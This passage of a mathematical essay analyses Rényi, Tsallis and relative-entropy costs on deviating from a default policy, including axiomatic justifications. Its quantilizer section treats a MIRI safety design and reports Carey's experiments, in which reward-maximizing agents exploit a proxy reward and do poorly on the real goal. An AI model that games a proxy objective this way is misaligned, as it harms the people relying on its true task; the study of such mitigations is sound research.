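Write r(x) for p(x)/q(x), and S for Σ p(x)^α q(x)^(1−α). We divide the Rényi divergence by α so that it agrees with the other costs for small deviations. The agent then maximizes

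Σ p(x) U(x) − (β/α) log(S) / (α − 1).

The derivative of S with respect to p(x) is α r(x)^(α−1), so every option in use satisfies

U(x) − ( β/(α−1) ) r(x)^(α−1) / S − λ = 0.

Now multiply by p(x) and sum over the options. Since Σ p(x) r(x)^(α−1) = S, this gives λ = Ū − β/(α−1), where Ū is the expected utility of the chosen policy. Substituting for λ,

r(x)^(α−1) = S [ 1 + (α−1)( U(x) − Ū )/β ].

*Maximum entropy principle for Renyi's and Tsallis' entropies* uses the same step for Rényi entropy, which corresponds to a uniform default. For orders α above 1, the agent gives zero probability to any option whose utility is at least β/(α−1) below Ū.

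The condition for a Tsallis cost is the same except that S is missing. So an agent with a Rényi cost and price β chooses as if it had a Tsallis cost and price β/S. At the default S is 1. As the agent moves away, S rises for orders above 1, so each further unit of Tsallis cost becomes cheaper, like a bulk discount. For orders below 1, S falls and further deviation becomes more expensive. Here are the policies in the running example, with q = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), U = (0, 1, 2) and β = 1:

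| Order | Tsallis policy | Rényi policy | β/S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | (0.195, 0.248, 0.556) | (0.210, 0.258, 0.531) | 1.077 |
| 2 | (0.150, 0.390, 0.460) | (0, 0.200, 0.800) | 0.300 |

At order 2 the discount is large enough for the agent to abandon the first option and pick the third 80% of the time.

The policy depends on the coefficient β/S, which itself depends on the policy. In *Foundations of entropy in complex systems*, Korbel (2026) describes a similar circularity in physics, the "self-referential temperature" of Tsallis thermodynamics. For control problems, *Variational Inference MPC using Tsallis Divergence* (2021) penalizes the Tsallis divergence directly and derives the optimal policy explicitly as a transformation of the prior.

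### A limit instead of a price

The difference between the two costs disappears if the agent has a fixed limit on deviation. For a given order,

R_α = log( 1 + (α−1) T_α ) / (α−1),

which rises with T_α. A limit on one divergence is therefore a limit on the other, and both allow exactly the same policies. *Power law distribution of Rényi entropy for equilibrium systems having nonadditive energy* makes the corresponding point about entropies, which reach their maximum together.

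For example, the Tsallis policy of order 2 in the table, (0.15, 0.39, 0.46), has a chi-squared divergence of 0.61 and a Rényi divergence of log 1.61 = 0.476. It is the best policy if the chi-squared divergence is limited to 0.61 or if the Rényi divergence is limited to 0.476. If the divergence is instead penalized with weight β, the agent reaches this policy at β = 1 with the Tsallis cost and at β = 1.61 with the Rényi cost.

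Korbel shows that this holds for any increasing transformation of an entropy, with the constrained optimum staying the same and only the multipliers changing. The same is true of relative entropy. If an agent's cost is based on exp( D(p‖q) ) instead of D(p‖q), its best policy is still an exponential tilt, but with β replaced by β exp( D(p‖q) ). Observing a single exponential tilt therefore can't show whether the cost is relative entropy or an increasing function of it, but observing how the tilt's strength changes with the stakes can.

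### Several local optima

A cost is convex if the cost of a mixture of two policies is never more than the weighted average of their costs. The Rényi divergences are convex in p for orders up to 1. For orders between 0 and 1, S is concave in p and so is its logarithm, and dividing by the negative number α − 1 makes the result convex. For orders above 1, S is convex, but its logarithm may not be.

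Van Erven and Harremoës give a counterexample with two options, one of which is very rare under the default. Once the agent picks the rare option often enough, its term dominates S, and the divergence is approximately

( α/(α−1) ) log p − log q,

where p and q are the rare option's probabilities. This is concave in p, so each further increase in p costs less than the one before.

Suppose the default picks the rare option 1% of the time, the order is 2, β is 1, and the rare option's utility is 2.5 higher than the common option's. There are then two local optima. At one, the agent picks the rare option 3.7% of the time, for a net gain of 0.057 over the common option's utility. At the other, it always picks the rare option, for a net gain of 0.197. Between them, the net gain drops as low as −0.398, so an agent that improved its policy in small steps from the default would stop at 3.7% and miss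 the better policy.

When the rare option's advantage passes 2.35, the best policy's probability of choosing it jumps from 3.5% to 100%. If the cost were half the chi-squared divergence, that probability would rise steadily and reach 100% only at an advantage of 100.

A limit on the divergence causes no such jump. Van Erven and Harremoës prove that, at every order, the divergence of a mixture of two policies from the default is at most the larger of the two policies' divergences, so the policies within the limit form a convex set. Expected utility is linear in p, so every local optimum on this set is also a global one. A limit of 3.23, for instance, makes the agent pick the rare option half the time, which it would not do under any penalty weight.

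### Capping the ratio

At infinite order, where only the largest ratio counts, a limit of log c means

p(x) ≤ c q(x) for every option x.

The optimal policy gives the highest-utility option as much probability as the cap allows, then the next highest, and so on until the probabilities add up to one. If an option were below its cap while a worse one had positive probability, shifting probability to the better one would raise expected utility. The policy therefore selects only from the top 1/c of the default's probability, ranked by utility, and the last option included may get less than its cap.

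With c = 2, the running example's third option gets 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, and the second gets the remaining 0.6, which equals its cap. The policy is (0, 0.6, 0.4), with an expected utility of 1.4. With c = 3, the policy is (0, 0.4, 0.6), and when c is 5 or more, the agent always picks the third option. The policy depends only on the order of the utilities, so raising the third option's utility from 2 to 4, or to 4,000, doesn't change it.

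If the agent pays β log c instead of having a limit, it again faces several local optima. (We leave out the division by α here, since it would make the cost vanish.) At β = 0.9 there are three:

| Policy | c | Net value |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 1 | 0.700 |
| (0, 0.6, 0.4) | 2 | 0.776 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 5 | 0.552 |

The best policy is the default when β is above 1.01, the middle policy when β is between 0.655 and 1.01, and the last policy when β is below 0.655. Since c is also the expected number of draws in exact rejection sampling, an agent penalized by the logarithm of that number would switch abruptly between these policies as β changed.

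### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the capped policy as a design for AI systems and called it a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it as picking a random action from a top fraction, such as the top 10%, of a distribution over actions, ranked by expected utility. The distribution might reflect how likely a person is to take each action. A quantilizer is meant to get some benefit from optimization without the extreme solutions that a maximizer may find when its utility function leaves out something people care about.

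Let H(x) ≥ 0 be the harm from option x that the utility function leaves out. Under the cap,

Σ p(x) H(x) ≤ c Σ q(x) H(x).

The expected harm is therefore at most c times what it would be under the default. Choosing from the top 10% makes it at most 10 times as large, and choosing from the top 1% makes it at most 100 times as large. This bound holds even if the agent doesn't know what the harm is or which options cause it.

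The cap is also necessary for this guarantee. If p(x) were greater than c q(x) for some option x, and only that option caused harm, the expected harm would be more than c times what it is under the default. So the policies that keep every possible expected harm within a factor of c of the default are exactly those that satisfy the cap, and the quantilizer has the highest expected utility among them. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proves Taylor's guarantee and its optimality along these lines.

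We can also express the worst case as a cost. If all we know is that the default's expected harm is at most k, the worst possible harm under p is k times the largest ratio p/q, which occurs when one option with that ratio causes all the harm. A cautious agent would then maximize

Σ p(x) U(x) − k max p(x)/q(x).

This penalty is proportional to c rather than log c, and it is convex in p, so every local optimum is also a global one. In the running example, the agent keeps its default if k is above 0.7, uses (0, 0.6, 0.4) if k is between 0.2 and 0.7, and always picks the third option if k is below 0.2. The penalty can also be derived from an imaginary adversary, as Ortega and Lee do for relative entropy. Limiting the adversary's average harm under the default to a fixed amount gives a penalty on the largest ratio.

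### Where the guarantee fails

The proof works only if H is non-negative. Suppose the utility function also leaves out benefits, so that the first option has a hidden benefit of 4 and the third a hidden harm of 10. Under the default these cancel, since 0.5 × 4 = 0.2 × 10. Under (0, 0.6, 0.4), the benefit disappears and the expected harm is 4. Scaling up both numbers can make the loss arbitrarily large, while the default's average stays at zero. Carey proves that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily large in both directions, only the default has a guarantee. If hidden harms are limited but hidden benefits aren't, the best guarantee comes from either following the default or maximizing U, not from anything in between.

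Repeated decisions also weaken the guarantee. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Rényi divergences add across independent decisions, so a cap of 2 on each of ten decisions allows a ratio of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 for the whole plan. If harms add up from one decision to the next, the total still at most doubles, but a harm that requires a particular sequence of actions can become 1,024 times as likely. To keep the ratio for the whole plan at 2, the agent would have to cap each decision at about 1.07, which would barely let it deviate from the default.

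The guarantee is weak if the default often causes serious harm, because the bound is c times the default's expected harm. It also doesn't ensure that quantilizing beats the default overall, because the extra harm can exceed the gain in utility.

Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks: driving a car out of a valley, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing video pinball. The agents learned from human demonstrations and had a reward that only approximated the real goal. In all three tasks, agents that maximized this reward scored well on it but poorly on the real goal, where the quantilizers did better. Quantilizing clearly beat plain imitation of the demonstrations only in the hopping task, using the top 1% of demonstrations, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. The theoretical guarantee applied only in pinball, and the trained agents only approximated the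 quantilizer's distribution, so these results test a practical method more than the theorem.

### What each order limits

The Rényi divergence of order α is log E_p[ r^(α−1) ] / (α−1), where r = p/q. As Mu and colleagues explain, the order therefore determines which moment of r is used. The divergence is the average of log r at order 1, the log of the average of r at order 2, and the log of the maximum of r at infinite order. The table shows what a limit of log 2 allows at each order. The last column is for a separate decision, in which the default picks one option once in a million times.

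| Order | Best policy in the example | Expected utility | Largest ratio | Highest probability of the rare option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.072, 0.215, 0.712) | 1.640 | 3.56 | 6.8% |
| 2 | (0.052, 0.415, 0.533) | 1.481 | 2.66 | 0.1% |
| Infinite | (0, 0.6, 0.4) | 1.400 | 2 | 0.0002% |

The policy (0, 0.6, 0.4) has a divergence of log 2 at every order because it only rules out an option. The lower orders also allow policies that have higher expected utility and raise some probability ratios above 2.

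The Rényi orders differ little for common options but enormously for rare ones. Under a relative-entropy limit of log 2, the agent can make a one-in-a-million option 68,000 times as likely. No positive limit on relative entropy, however small, bounds the probability ratio for every option, because a rare enough option can have a huge ratio while adding little to the relative entropy.

A limit on relative entropy can still bound expected harm, but only with more information about the harm. The free energy can't exceed its maximum, so if we treat H as a utility, then for every β > 0,

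E_p[H] ≤ β D(p‖q) + β log E_q[ exp(H/β) ].

The bound depends on an exponential average of the harm under the default. At order 2, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

E_p[H] ≤ √( 1 + χ² ) √( E_q[H²] ),

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence, so the average squared harm is enough. At infinite order, the average harm is enough. The higher the order, the less we need to know about rare, severe harms to get a guarantee, and the less utility the agent can gain under a given limit. If the harm has such a heavy tail under the default that its exponential average is infinite for every β, then no positive limit on relative entropy bounds the expected harm.

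## Consistency conditions on the policy itself

Conditions on the policy are easier to check than conditions on the cost, and some are strong enough to determine the cost.

### Odds that ignore a third option

In the running example, raising the third option's utility from 2 to 4 leaves the odds of option 1 against option 2 at 0.61 under relative entropy, but lowers them from 0.38 to 0 under halved chi-squared. Relative entropy is the only f-divergence that keeps such odds fixed in every problem with three or more options.

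To prove this, let k be the derivative of f, scaled as before so that k(1) = 0 and k′(1) = 1, and let r be the ratio p/q. Subtracting the first-order conditions for options 1 and 2 removes the multiplier λ:

β [ k(r₁) − k(r₂) ] = U₁ − U₂.

Take any positive numbers a and b. Choose a default under which options 1 and 2 are so rare that the ratios (a, 1) and (ab, b) both leave some probability for option 3, and choose utilities that lead the agent to r₁ = a and r₂ = 1. Now change only U₃. As it rises, option 3 takes over and r₂ falls continuously toward zero. As it falls, options 1 and 2 absorb nearly all the probability. At some value of U₃ we therefore have r₂ = b, and if the odds have not moved, r₁ = ab. Since U₁ − U₂ is the same as before,

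k(ab) − k(b) = k(a) − k(1), and so k(ab) = k(a) + k(b).

As in the proof about Bregman divergences, an increasing k with this property must be a logarithm. The scaling makes it log t, so h is the exponential function and the cost is relative entropy. (The argument still holds with further options if their utilities are low enough.) With only two options, the condition excludes nothing because there is no third utility to change.

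### Luce's choice axiom

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce's 1959 choice axiom is a similar condition. It requires the odds between two options to be the same whatever other options are available. When every option has positive probability, this is equivalent to giving each option a fixed positive weight v(x) and choosing it with probability v(x) divided by the total weight of the available options. The exponential tilt has this form, with v(x) = q(x) exp(U(x)/β). Removing an option has the same effect as lowering its utility without limit, provided the remaining options keep the same default probabilities relative to one another.

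Psychologists and economists have long disputed whether Luce's axiom describes how people choose and whether rationality requires it. Gerard Debreu objected in 1960 that it mishandles near-duplicates, a problem that later writers illustrated with red and blue buses. Suppose a commuter chooses between a car and a red bus, and some of the buses are then painted blue. The axiom keeps the odds of the car against the red bus the same, so the commuter takes the car less often even though only the color of some buses has changed. Relative entropy avoids this if the default policy splits the old bus probability between the two colors. The odds between two options are independent of the other options when the default is fixed, but the default may change with the menu.

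A menu can also carry information about the options on it. Luce and Howard Raiffa described a diner who orders salmon rather than steak in an unfamiliar restaurant, then switches to steak on hearing that the kitchen also serves snails. The diner dislikes snails but takes them as a sign of a good cook. The switch is rational because the news raised the steak's expected quality. The proof above excludes this case by holding the first two utilities fixed.

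Even with fixed utilities and no duplicates, it is hard to see why rationality should settle these odds. Standard principles of rational choice identify the best option, but they don't determine how an agent should divide the remaining probability among the others when the cost of deviating keeps it from always picking the best. When the third option improves, the agent forgoes more utility for every unit of probability it leaves on options 1 and 2, so it cuts both. Under relative entropy, it cuts them by the same proportion. Under halved chi-squared, it reduces both ratios p/q by the same amount, which is a larger proportional cut for the worse option. Both agents consistently maximize expected utility minus their cost. The case for Luce's axiom seems to me to rest more on convenience, since a modeler who accepts it can predict the odds of fish against meat without knowing about the pizza.

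### Least deviation for a given result

John Shore and Rodney Johnson started in 1980 from a question about beliefs. Someone has a prior distribution and learns the average of some quantity. Which distribution should replace the prior? The question has a direct counterpart in choice: an agent has a default policy and must reach a given expected utility. Which policy should it use? Shore and Johnson assume that the answer minimizes some function of the new distribution and the old one. Their four axioms, put in terms of choice, are:

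1. **Uniqueness.** Each task has one answer.
2. **Invariance.** Renaming the options, or changing the units that describe them, doesn't change the answer.
3. **Subset independence.** If a task sets separate targets for fish dishes and meat dishes, the agent ends up with the same policy within each category whether it treats the categories separately or the whole menu at once.
4. **System independence.** If the agent has one target for its dish and another for its route home, it gets the same answer whether it treats the two choices separately or together.

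Shore and Johnson concluded that the agent must minimize relative entropy. More exactly, it must minimize relative entropy or an increasing function of it.

The third axiom makes the cost equivalent to a sum with one term per option. Caticha and Giffin (2006), in *Updating Probabilities*, explain two further steps that bring in the default q. Invariance restricts each term to the form m f(p/m) for some reference density m. The principle that an agent with no task should keep its default then makes m equal to q, so the sum is an f-divergence.

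The fourth axiom then has to pick out f. Give the agent a target for the dish x and another for the route y, with a default that treats them as independent. At the minimum,

k( r(x, y) ) = a(x) + b(y),

where a(x) depends only on the dish's utility and b(y) only on the route's. Suppose the joint answer is the product of the two separate answers, so that r(x, y) = r₁(x) r₂(y). Then k turns products into sums, and it is a logarithm again. This is closely related to the condition on odds, because under a product policy the odds between two dishes are the same on every route.

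Other f-divergences make the choices dependent. In the earlier example with two dishes and two routes, suppose the targets require each better option 75% of the time. The policy that meets both targets with the least chi-squared divergence is (0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0), which never picks both worse options. The correlation between choosing the better dish and choosing the better route is −1/3, although each target constrains only one choice.

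In 1991 Csiszár gave a version that doesn't assume the agent minimizes anything. He considers rules that, given a prior guess, pick one answer from any set of candidates defined by linear constraints. One axiom is that if the answer under some constraints also satisfies stricter ones, it is still the answer under the stricter ones. Together with a locality condition similar to subset independence and some regularity conditions, this axiom implies that the rule minimizes a sum of separate terms.

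Further axioms narrow the choice of terms in the sum. Suppose the agent first meets the target for its dish, takes the resulting policy as its new default, and then meets both targets. If it must end with the same policy as it would by meeting both at once, the sum is a Bregman divergence. Relative entropy and squared distance both satisfy this condition. Only relative entropy remains if the resulting policy must also be a product whenever the default is a product and the targets concern its two parts separately. Csiszár's approach makes it easier to see what a critic of relative entropy would have to reject, because someone can accept the stepwise condition and reject the product condition.

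### What "independent" means

The dispute over Shore and Johnson also concerns the product. Their fourth axiom requires separate and joint treatment to agree, but their proof requires the joint answer to be a product. Uffink (1997) objected in *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?* that the uniqueness proofs are flawed or rest on unreasonably strong assumptions. He found that rules maximizing Rényi entropies also meet the reasonable part of the requirements.

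Caticha and Giffin's distinction between believing and knowing that two systems are independent helps to explain how this can happen. An agent that only *believes* they are independent searches over all joint distributions, so the cost itself has to keep them independent when no evidence links them. This requirement leads to relative entropy. An agent that *knows* they are independent considers only product distributions. Under a Tsallis cost of any order α, the sum Σ p^α q^(1−α) then splits into two factors, so minimizing the joint cost minimizes each separate cost. A cost that mixes relative entropy with chi-squared divergence fails even this weaker test, because a large deviation in the route gives chi-squared more weight in the choice of dish.

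Caticha and Giffin prove that for identical systems the weaker test leaves exactly this one-parameter family, in which they include both directions of relative entropy. They then argue that a single rule for all independent systems must have order 1.

Pressé, Ghosh and colleagues (2013) give the clearest defense of the strong reading in *Nonadditive Entropies Yield Probability Distributions with Biases not Warranted by the Data*. They take independence to mean that the joint probability of two systems is the product of their separate probabilities unless the data link the systems. They work out the joint probabilities that a Tsallis entropy would presuppose instead, and call the resulting correlations spurious. Additivity alone doesn't prevent these correlations. The Burg entropy, a sum of log p, is additive in their sense but still correlates systems that nothing in the data connects. As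 a cost, it corresponds to reversed relative entropy from a uniform default.

Tsallis (2015), in *Conceptual Inadequacy of the Shore and Johnson Axioms for Wide Classes*, replied that the axiom doesn't apply to strongly correlated systems. He treats independence as a property of the system, in which each added part multiplies the number of possible states by a roughly constant factor. For example, choosing freely whether to travel on each of N days gives 2^N plans. Choosing the first and last day of one unbroken trip gives only about N²/2 plans. The logarithm of this smaller number grows much more slowly than N, while the Tsallis entropy of order 1/2 grows in proportion to N. Tsallis considers such proportional growth a thermodynamic requirement and calls for axioms that would cover strongly correlated systems.

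An agent with a default policy can handle the trips more simply, by using a default that gives probability only to unbroken trips. Relative entropy then prevents any chosen policy from giving probability to broken ones. Pressé and colleagues recommend this approach in general, with structure entering through the constraints or the prior rather than through the entropy.

Jizba and Korbel (2018), in *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference*, read the axiom as allowing correlations in the joint answer, because having no information about an interaction is different from having no interaction. Under this reading, independence applies only to the constraints, and the axioms permit every functional equivalent to Σ p^α with α > 0. Shannon's entropy, the case α = 1, becomes unique only with an extra axiom that they call strong system independence, which lets us treat disjoint systems as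 having independent distributions. *Generalized Maximum Entropy* (2025) lists both versions and also states that Shore and Johnson's formal proof used the stronger one.

Jizba and Korbel are right about the gap between the axiom and the proof, but their own derivation sets the entropy of the joint distribution equal to the product of the entropies of its two parts, while claiming not to assume that the parts are independent. For sums of powers, this rule fails once the parts are correlated. For example, with the policy (0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0), the joint sum of squares is 0.375, but the product of the two parts' sums of squares is 0.391.

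The failure affects the answers too. Take three equally likely dishes with utilities 0, 1 and 2 and a target of 1.2 for expected utility, and two equally likely routes with a target of 80% for the better one. Here is how often an agent with a Tsallis or Rényi cost of order 3 picks each dish:

| Treatment | Worst dish | Middle dish | Best dish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dish alone | 0.228 | 0.343 | 0.428 |
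| Dish and route together, correlation allowed | 0.236 | 0.328 | 0.436 |

Separate and joint treatment give different results for the dish itself, so the cost violates the fourth axiom as Jizba and Korbel word it. The wider class as a whole satisfies that axiom only if the agent searches only independent policies, which is Caticha and Giffin's second situation.

The physical evidence for the wider class doesn't settle the question for agents. Jizba and Korbel point to particles from high-energy proton collisions, whose momenta best fit distributions with orders between 1.05 and 1.10, which is a reason to expect hidden correlations among the particles. *Learn your entropy from informative data* (2023) similarly argues that assuming independence isn't neutral when the data don't show whether it holds. But a diner decides whether to link the dish and the route, rather than guessing whether they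 are linked. For the diner, the strong reading amounts to a plausible rule that an agent shouldn't coordinate two choices unless some goal rewards it.

### Recovering the cost from the policy

Pressé and colleagues note that Shannon's entropy can also produce power laws if the constraint fixes the average of a logarithm. Tsallis answers that suitable constraints can make any admissible entropy yield any distribution. Likewise, a suitable utility function can make any admissible cost yield any policy, so we can't infer an agent's cost from a single decision, though we can from its responses to every possible utility function.

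When an agent has two equally likely options and β = 1, its cost of deviating can be recovered by gradually raising the utility advantage of the first option and recording how often the agent picks it. At each point the advantage equals the marginal cost of picking that option slightly more often, because otherwise the agent would adjust. The cost of reaching a probability p is therefore the area under the curve of required advantage against probability, from 0.5 to p. If the required advantage at probability π is log(π/(1−π)), the cost is the relative entropy, which is 0.131 at p = 0.75. If it is 4(π − 0.5), the cost is half the chi-squared divergence, which is 0.125 at the same p.

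The same method works with any number of options. Suppose the agent maximizes expected utility minus β C(p, q), where C is smooth in p, and chooses the exponential tilt at the same β for every U. The first-order condition is

∂C/∂p(x) = ( U(x) − λ )/β.

Under the tilt, U(x)/β equals log( p(x)/q(x) ) plus a constant. Every policy that keeps all the options is the tilt for some U, so at every such policy

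∂C/∂p(x) = log( p(x)/q(x) ) + a constant shared by all options.

The constant drops out when we move along a path on which the probabilities sum to one. Integrating along the straight line from q to p then gives C(p, q) − C(q, q) = D(p‖q). Since C(q, q) is zero, C(p, q) = D(p‖q). We didn't need to assume an f-divergence, the chain rule or additivity.

This also extends the result about odds from f-divergences to any smooth cost. Suppose the cost keeps every option in use and keeps the odds between any two options independent of the other utilities. With three or more options, the odds of 1 against 3 are the odds of 1 against 2 times the odds of 2 against 3, so this product can't depend on U₂. The probabilities must therefore be proportional to weights w_x(U(x)), each depending only on that option's own utility. Adding a constant to all utilities doesn't change the best policy, so it must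 multiply every weight by the same factor. Only exponential weights with a common rate satisfy this, given that higher utility never lowers an option's probability. When all utilities are equal the agent keeps its default, so the policy is the tilt, with weights proportional to q(x) exp(U(x)/β′) for some fixed β′, and the cost is a multiple of relative entropy.

This argument depends on the coefficient β being fixed. If the cost is φ(D), where D is relative entropy and φ is increasing and convex, the agent still chooses an exponential tilt, as in the earlier case of exp(D). But the coefficient is now β φ′(D), which rises as the policy moves away from the default. The table uses φ(D) = D + D² and β = 1 in the running example.

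| Utilities | Effective price | Odds of option 1 against option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 2) | 1.36 | 0.80 |
| (0, 1, 4) | 1.88 | 0.98 |
| (0, 2, 4) | 1.79 | 0.54 |

Each policy taken alone is exactly an exponential tilt of the default, but improving the third option changes the odds between the other two because it changes the weight on relative entropy. Doubling all the utilities, as in the last row, raises the utility term in the log odds by only about 52%. Dean and Neligh's participants also responded weakly to rewards, which is consistent with this.

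### Which objectives have the right maximum

The recovery argument takes it for granted that the agent maximizes *expected* utility minus a cost. Rubin (2026), in *A Uniqueness Theorem for Exact Separable Log-Partition Decompositions*, drops this assumption and starts from the height of the maximum instead. Set β = 1, and let J(p; q, U) be an objective for policies that keep every option. It has to meet three conditions:

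1. **Separability.** J is a reward term R(p, U) minus a cost term C(p, q). The reward term ignores the default and the cost term ignores the utilities.
2. **Non-negativity.** J never exceeds log Z, the value under relative entropy, so the gap between log Z and J is never negative.
3. **Tightness.** J equals log Z when p is the exponential tilt.

Rubin proves that J must then be the free energy, and that log Z exceeds it by D(p‖t), where t is the tilt. The reward term is expected utility and the cost term is relative entropy, except for an amount that depends only on p and cancels between them. The theorem doesn't assume continuity, convexity or measurability, or that the difference between log Z and J is a divergence.

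The proof measures how far the reward term departs from expected utility. Call the departure e(p, U), and fix p. For any U we can find a default for which p is exactly the tilt, namely one proportional to p(x) exp(−U(x)). Tightness then fixes the cost term at that default as the relative entropy plus e(p, U). Keep this default and change the utilities to V. Non-negativity gives

e(p, V) − e(p, U) ≤ D(p‖t′), with t′ proportional to p(x) exp( V(x) − U(x) ).

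For a small change in utility, the right-hand side is proportional to the square of the change, so dividing the move from U to V into many small steps and adding up their bounds gives a smaller total. With two equally likely options and a change of 1 in one utility, the total is 0.120 for a single step, 0.0125 for ten steps and 0.00125 for a hundred. It shrinks to zero as the number of steps grows, and swapping U and V gives the same bound in the other direction, so e doesn't depend on the utilities.

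Each condition is necessary. Subtracting a fixed amount from the free energy keeps it separable and below log Z, but its maximum no longer reaches log Z. Subtracting an extra D(p‖t) leaves the maximum's position and height unchanged, but the new objective is not separable because it contains log Z, which mixes the default with the utilities. To show that non-negativity is necessary, Rubin adds a term that is zero at the tilt and can be positive or negative elsewhere. In one version with two options and a tilt of (0.4, 0.6), the objective at the policy (0.5, 0.5) exceeds log Z by 0.385.

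Ortega and Lee observed that one can construct an objective for any given policy. Rubin's theorem limits the choice of objective when its maximum must also have the right value and the default and the utilities must stay in separate terms. Keeping them separate is reasonable in a theory of deliberation, since what the agent gains from a task shouldn't depend on its habits, and the effort of leaving a habit shouldn't depend on the payoff.

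The other two conditions already contain log Z and the exponential tilt. Expected utility minus a Tsallis or Rényi cost is separable, and it fails only because its maximum has a different value or occurs at a different policy. The theorem therefore gives no reason to accept the tilt to someone who doubts that agents should choose by it. Using the theorem to justify relative entropy requires separate grounds for valuing a decision problem at β log Z.

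## Axioms on preferences and on the value of a decision

One way to justify valuing a decision problem at β log Z is to place axioms on the value itself. In principle, we can measure this value by offering the agent sure payoffs instead of the decision. We write V(U) for the value of a problem with utilities U, given a default policy q.

### Raising every utility by the same amount

Suppose the value is a generalized mean,

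V(U) = g⁻¹( E_q[ g(U) ] ),

where g is continuous and increasing. The agent transforms each utility by g, averages the results under the default, and transforms back. With g(u) = u this is the default's expected utility, and with g(u) = exp(u/β) it is β log Z. (A reason for assuming this form comes later, from decisions made in stages.)

A further axiom, translation invariance, requires that adding c to every utility adds c to the value. Any agent that maximizes expected utility minus a penalty for deviation satisfies it, because the agent gets the extra c under every policy. Many generalized means violate it. With g(u) = u², for example, two equally likely options worth 0 and 2 have a value of 1.414. Adding 1 to both utilities raises the value to 2.236, an increase of only 0.822.

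To find the functions g that pass, fix c and let h be the function that turns g(u) into g(u + c). Write Y for g(U). Applying g to both sides of V(U + c) = V(U) + c gives

E_q[ h(Y) ] = h( E_q[Y] ).

If this holds for every Y, the graph of h is a straight line, so g(u + c) = m(c) g(u) + n(c). Adding a constant to g doesn't change V, so we can set g(0) = 0, and then n(c) = g(c). Since u and c are interchangeable,

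m(c) g(u) + g(c) = m(u) g(c) + g(u),

which makes m(u) − 1 a constant multiple of g(u), say k g(u). Therefore

g(u + c) = g(u) + g(c) + k g(u) g(c).

If k is zero, g is linear. Otherwise 1 + k g turns sums into products, so it equals exp(au) for some a other than zero, and

V(U) = (1/a) log E_q[ exp(aU) ].

Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, credit this result to Gerber's work on insurance premiums and also cite Nagumo and de Finetti.

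The argument doesn't determine the sign of a. In the running example, with q = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and U = (0, 1, 2), the value is 1.027 for a = 1, 0.700 in the linear case and 0.450 for a = −1. An agent that can keep its default without penalty never values a problem below the default's expected utility, so a can't be negative for a deliberating agent. When a is positive, it equals 1/β.

The value under halved chi-squared cost is translation invariant but neither linear nor exponential, so it isn't a generalized mean at all.

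### From the value back to the cost

Suppose we know V(U) for every U. Let K(p) be the total charge, in units of utility, for choosing by policy p. The agent could use p in any problem, so V(U) is at least E_p[U] − K(p), and therefore

K(p) ≥ E_p[U] − V(U).

Every decision problem gives a lower bound on the cost of p. When the value is the free energy, the identity we used to maximize it shows that this bound equals β D(p‖q) − β D(p‖t), where t is the exponential tilt for U. The bound is highest when t equals p, which happens at U(x) = β log( p(x)/q(x) ), so the cost implied by the free-energy values is the relative entropy multiplied by β, β D(p‖q).

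For the policy (0.179, 0.292, 0.529) and β = 1, the utilities (0, 0, 1) give a lower bound of 0.234 on the policy's relative entropy from the default policy. The utilities (0, 1, 2), for which the policy is optimal, give 0.323, which equals the relative entropy.

This method, known as convex duality, recovers any convex cost exactly, apart from technicalities about continuity. If the cost isn't convex, as with a Rényi divergence of order 2, the method recovers only the largest convex function that never exceeds the cost. The values contain no information about policies that the agent wouldn't choose in any problem.

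Lacker (2015), in *Law Invariant Risk Measures and Information Divergences*, works out which costs correspond to which values. He considers values that are convex, monotone, translation invariant, zero when all utilities are zero, and law invariant. Law invariance means that the value depends only on how likely the default is to produce each level of utility. These values match, one to one, the costs that

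1. are zero at the default;
2. are infinite if the agent uses an option that the default excludes;
3. are convex in p, and lower semicontinuous;
4. satisfy the data-processing inequality.

The data-processing inequality is the counterpart of law invariance. Someone who doubts the inequality can therefore consider behavior instead, and ask whether the agent would be indifferent between two menus with the same default distribution of utility if the good and bad options look alike on only one of them.

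### Valuing a decision in stages

Suppose four options are equally likely under the default. Two of them, worth 0 and 0.4, form one category, and the other two, worth 0.2 and 1.0, form another. An agent can value the four options at once. Or it can value each pair separately and then treat the choice between categories as a decision whose utilities are those two values. At β = 1 the results are:

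| Cost | First pair | Second pair | All four, in stages | All four, at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halved chi-squared | 0.220 | 0.680 | 0.476 | 0.470 |
| Relative entropy | 0.220 | 0.678 | 0.475 | 0.475 |

Under relative entropy, exp(V/β) for each category is the average of exp(U/β) within it under the default policy. Averaging these values over the categories, again under the default policy, gives the average over all the options, however we group them. This result also follows from the chain rule for costs.

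For halved chi-squared, let m and v be the mean and variance of utility within a category under the default. As long as no option drops out, the staged value exceeds the one-step value by

Cov(m, v) / (2β²) + Var(v) / (8β³),

where the covariance and variance are taken across categories. In the example this is 0.006 + 0.00045. Staging raises the value here because the better category is also the more variable one. If the pairs are worth 0.6 and 1.0, and 0 and 0.8, the better category is the less variable one, and staging lowers the value from 0.670 to 0.664. The same menu has a different value for each way of drawing the tree.

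Kupper and Schachermayer show how much follows from ruling this out. In their setting, information arrives over time, with a new continuous random number in each period, and the agent assigns a value to every bounded utility that depends on these numbers. With the signs changed to match the ones here, their conditions are:

1. **Law invariance.** The value depends only on the distribution of utility.
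2. **Translation invariance.** Adding a known amount to utility adds that amount to the value, and a utility of zero has value zero.
3. **Monotonicity.** Higher utility never lowers the value.
4. **Relevance.** A possible loss, with no possible gain, has a value below zero.
5. **Time consistency.** If the agent replaces the final utilities with the values it will assign to them at a later date, today's value doesn't change.

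The only values that satisfy all five axioms are (1/a) log E[exp(aU)], including the expectation at a = 0 and the worst case as a goes to minus infinity. The best case, where a is plus infinity, violates the relevance axiom because a perfectly rational agent loses nothing when one of several equally good options gets worse. An agent penalized for deviating from its default policy does lose something, because it has to steer away from the worse option.

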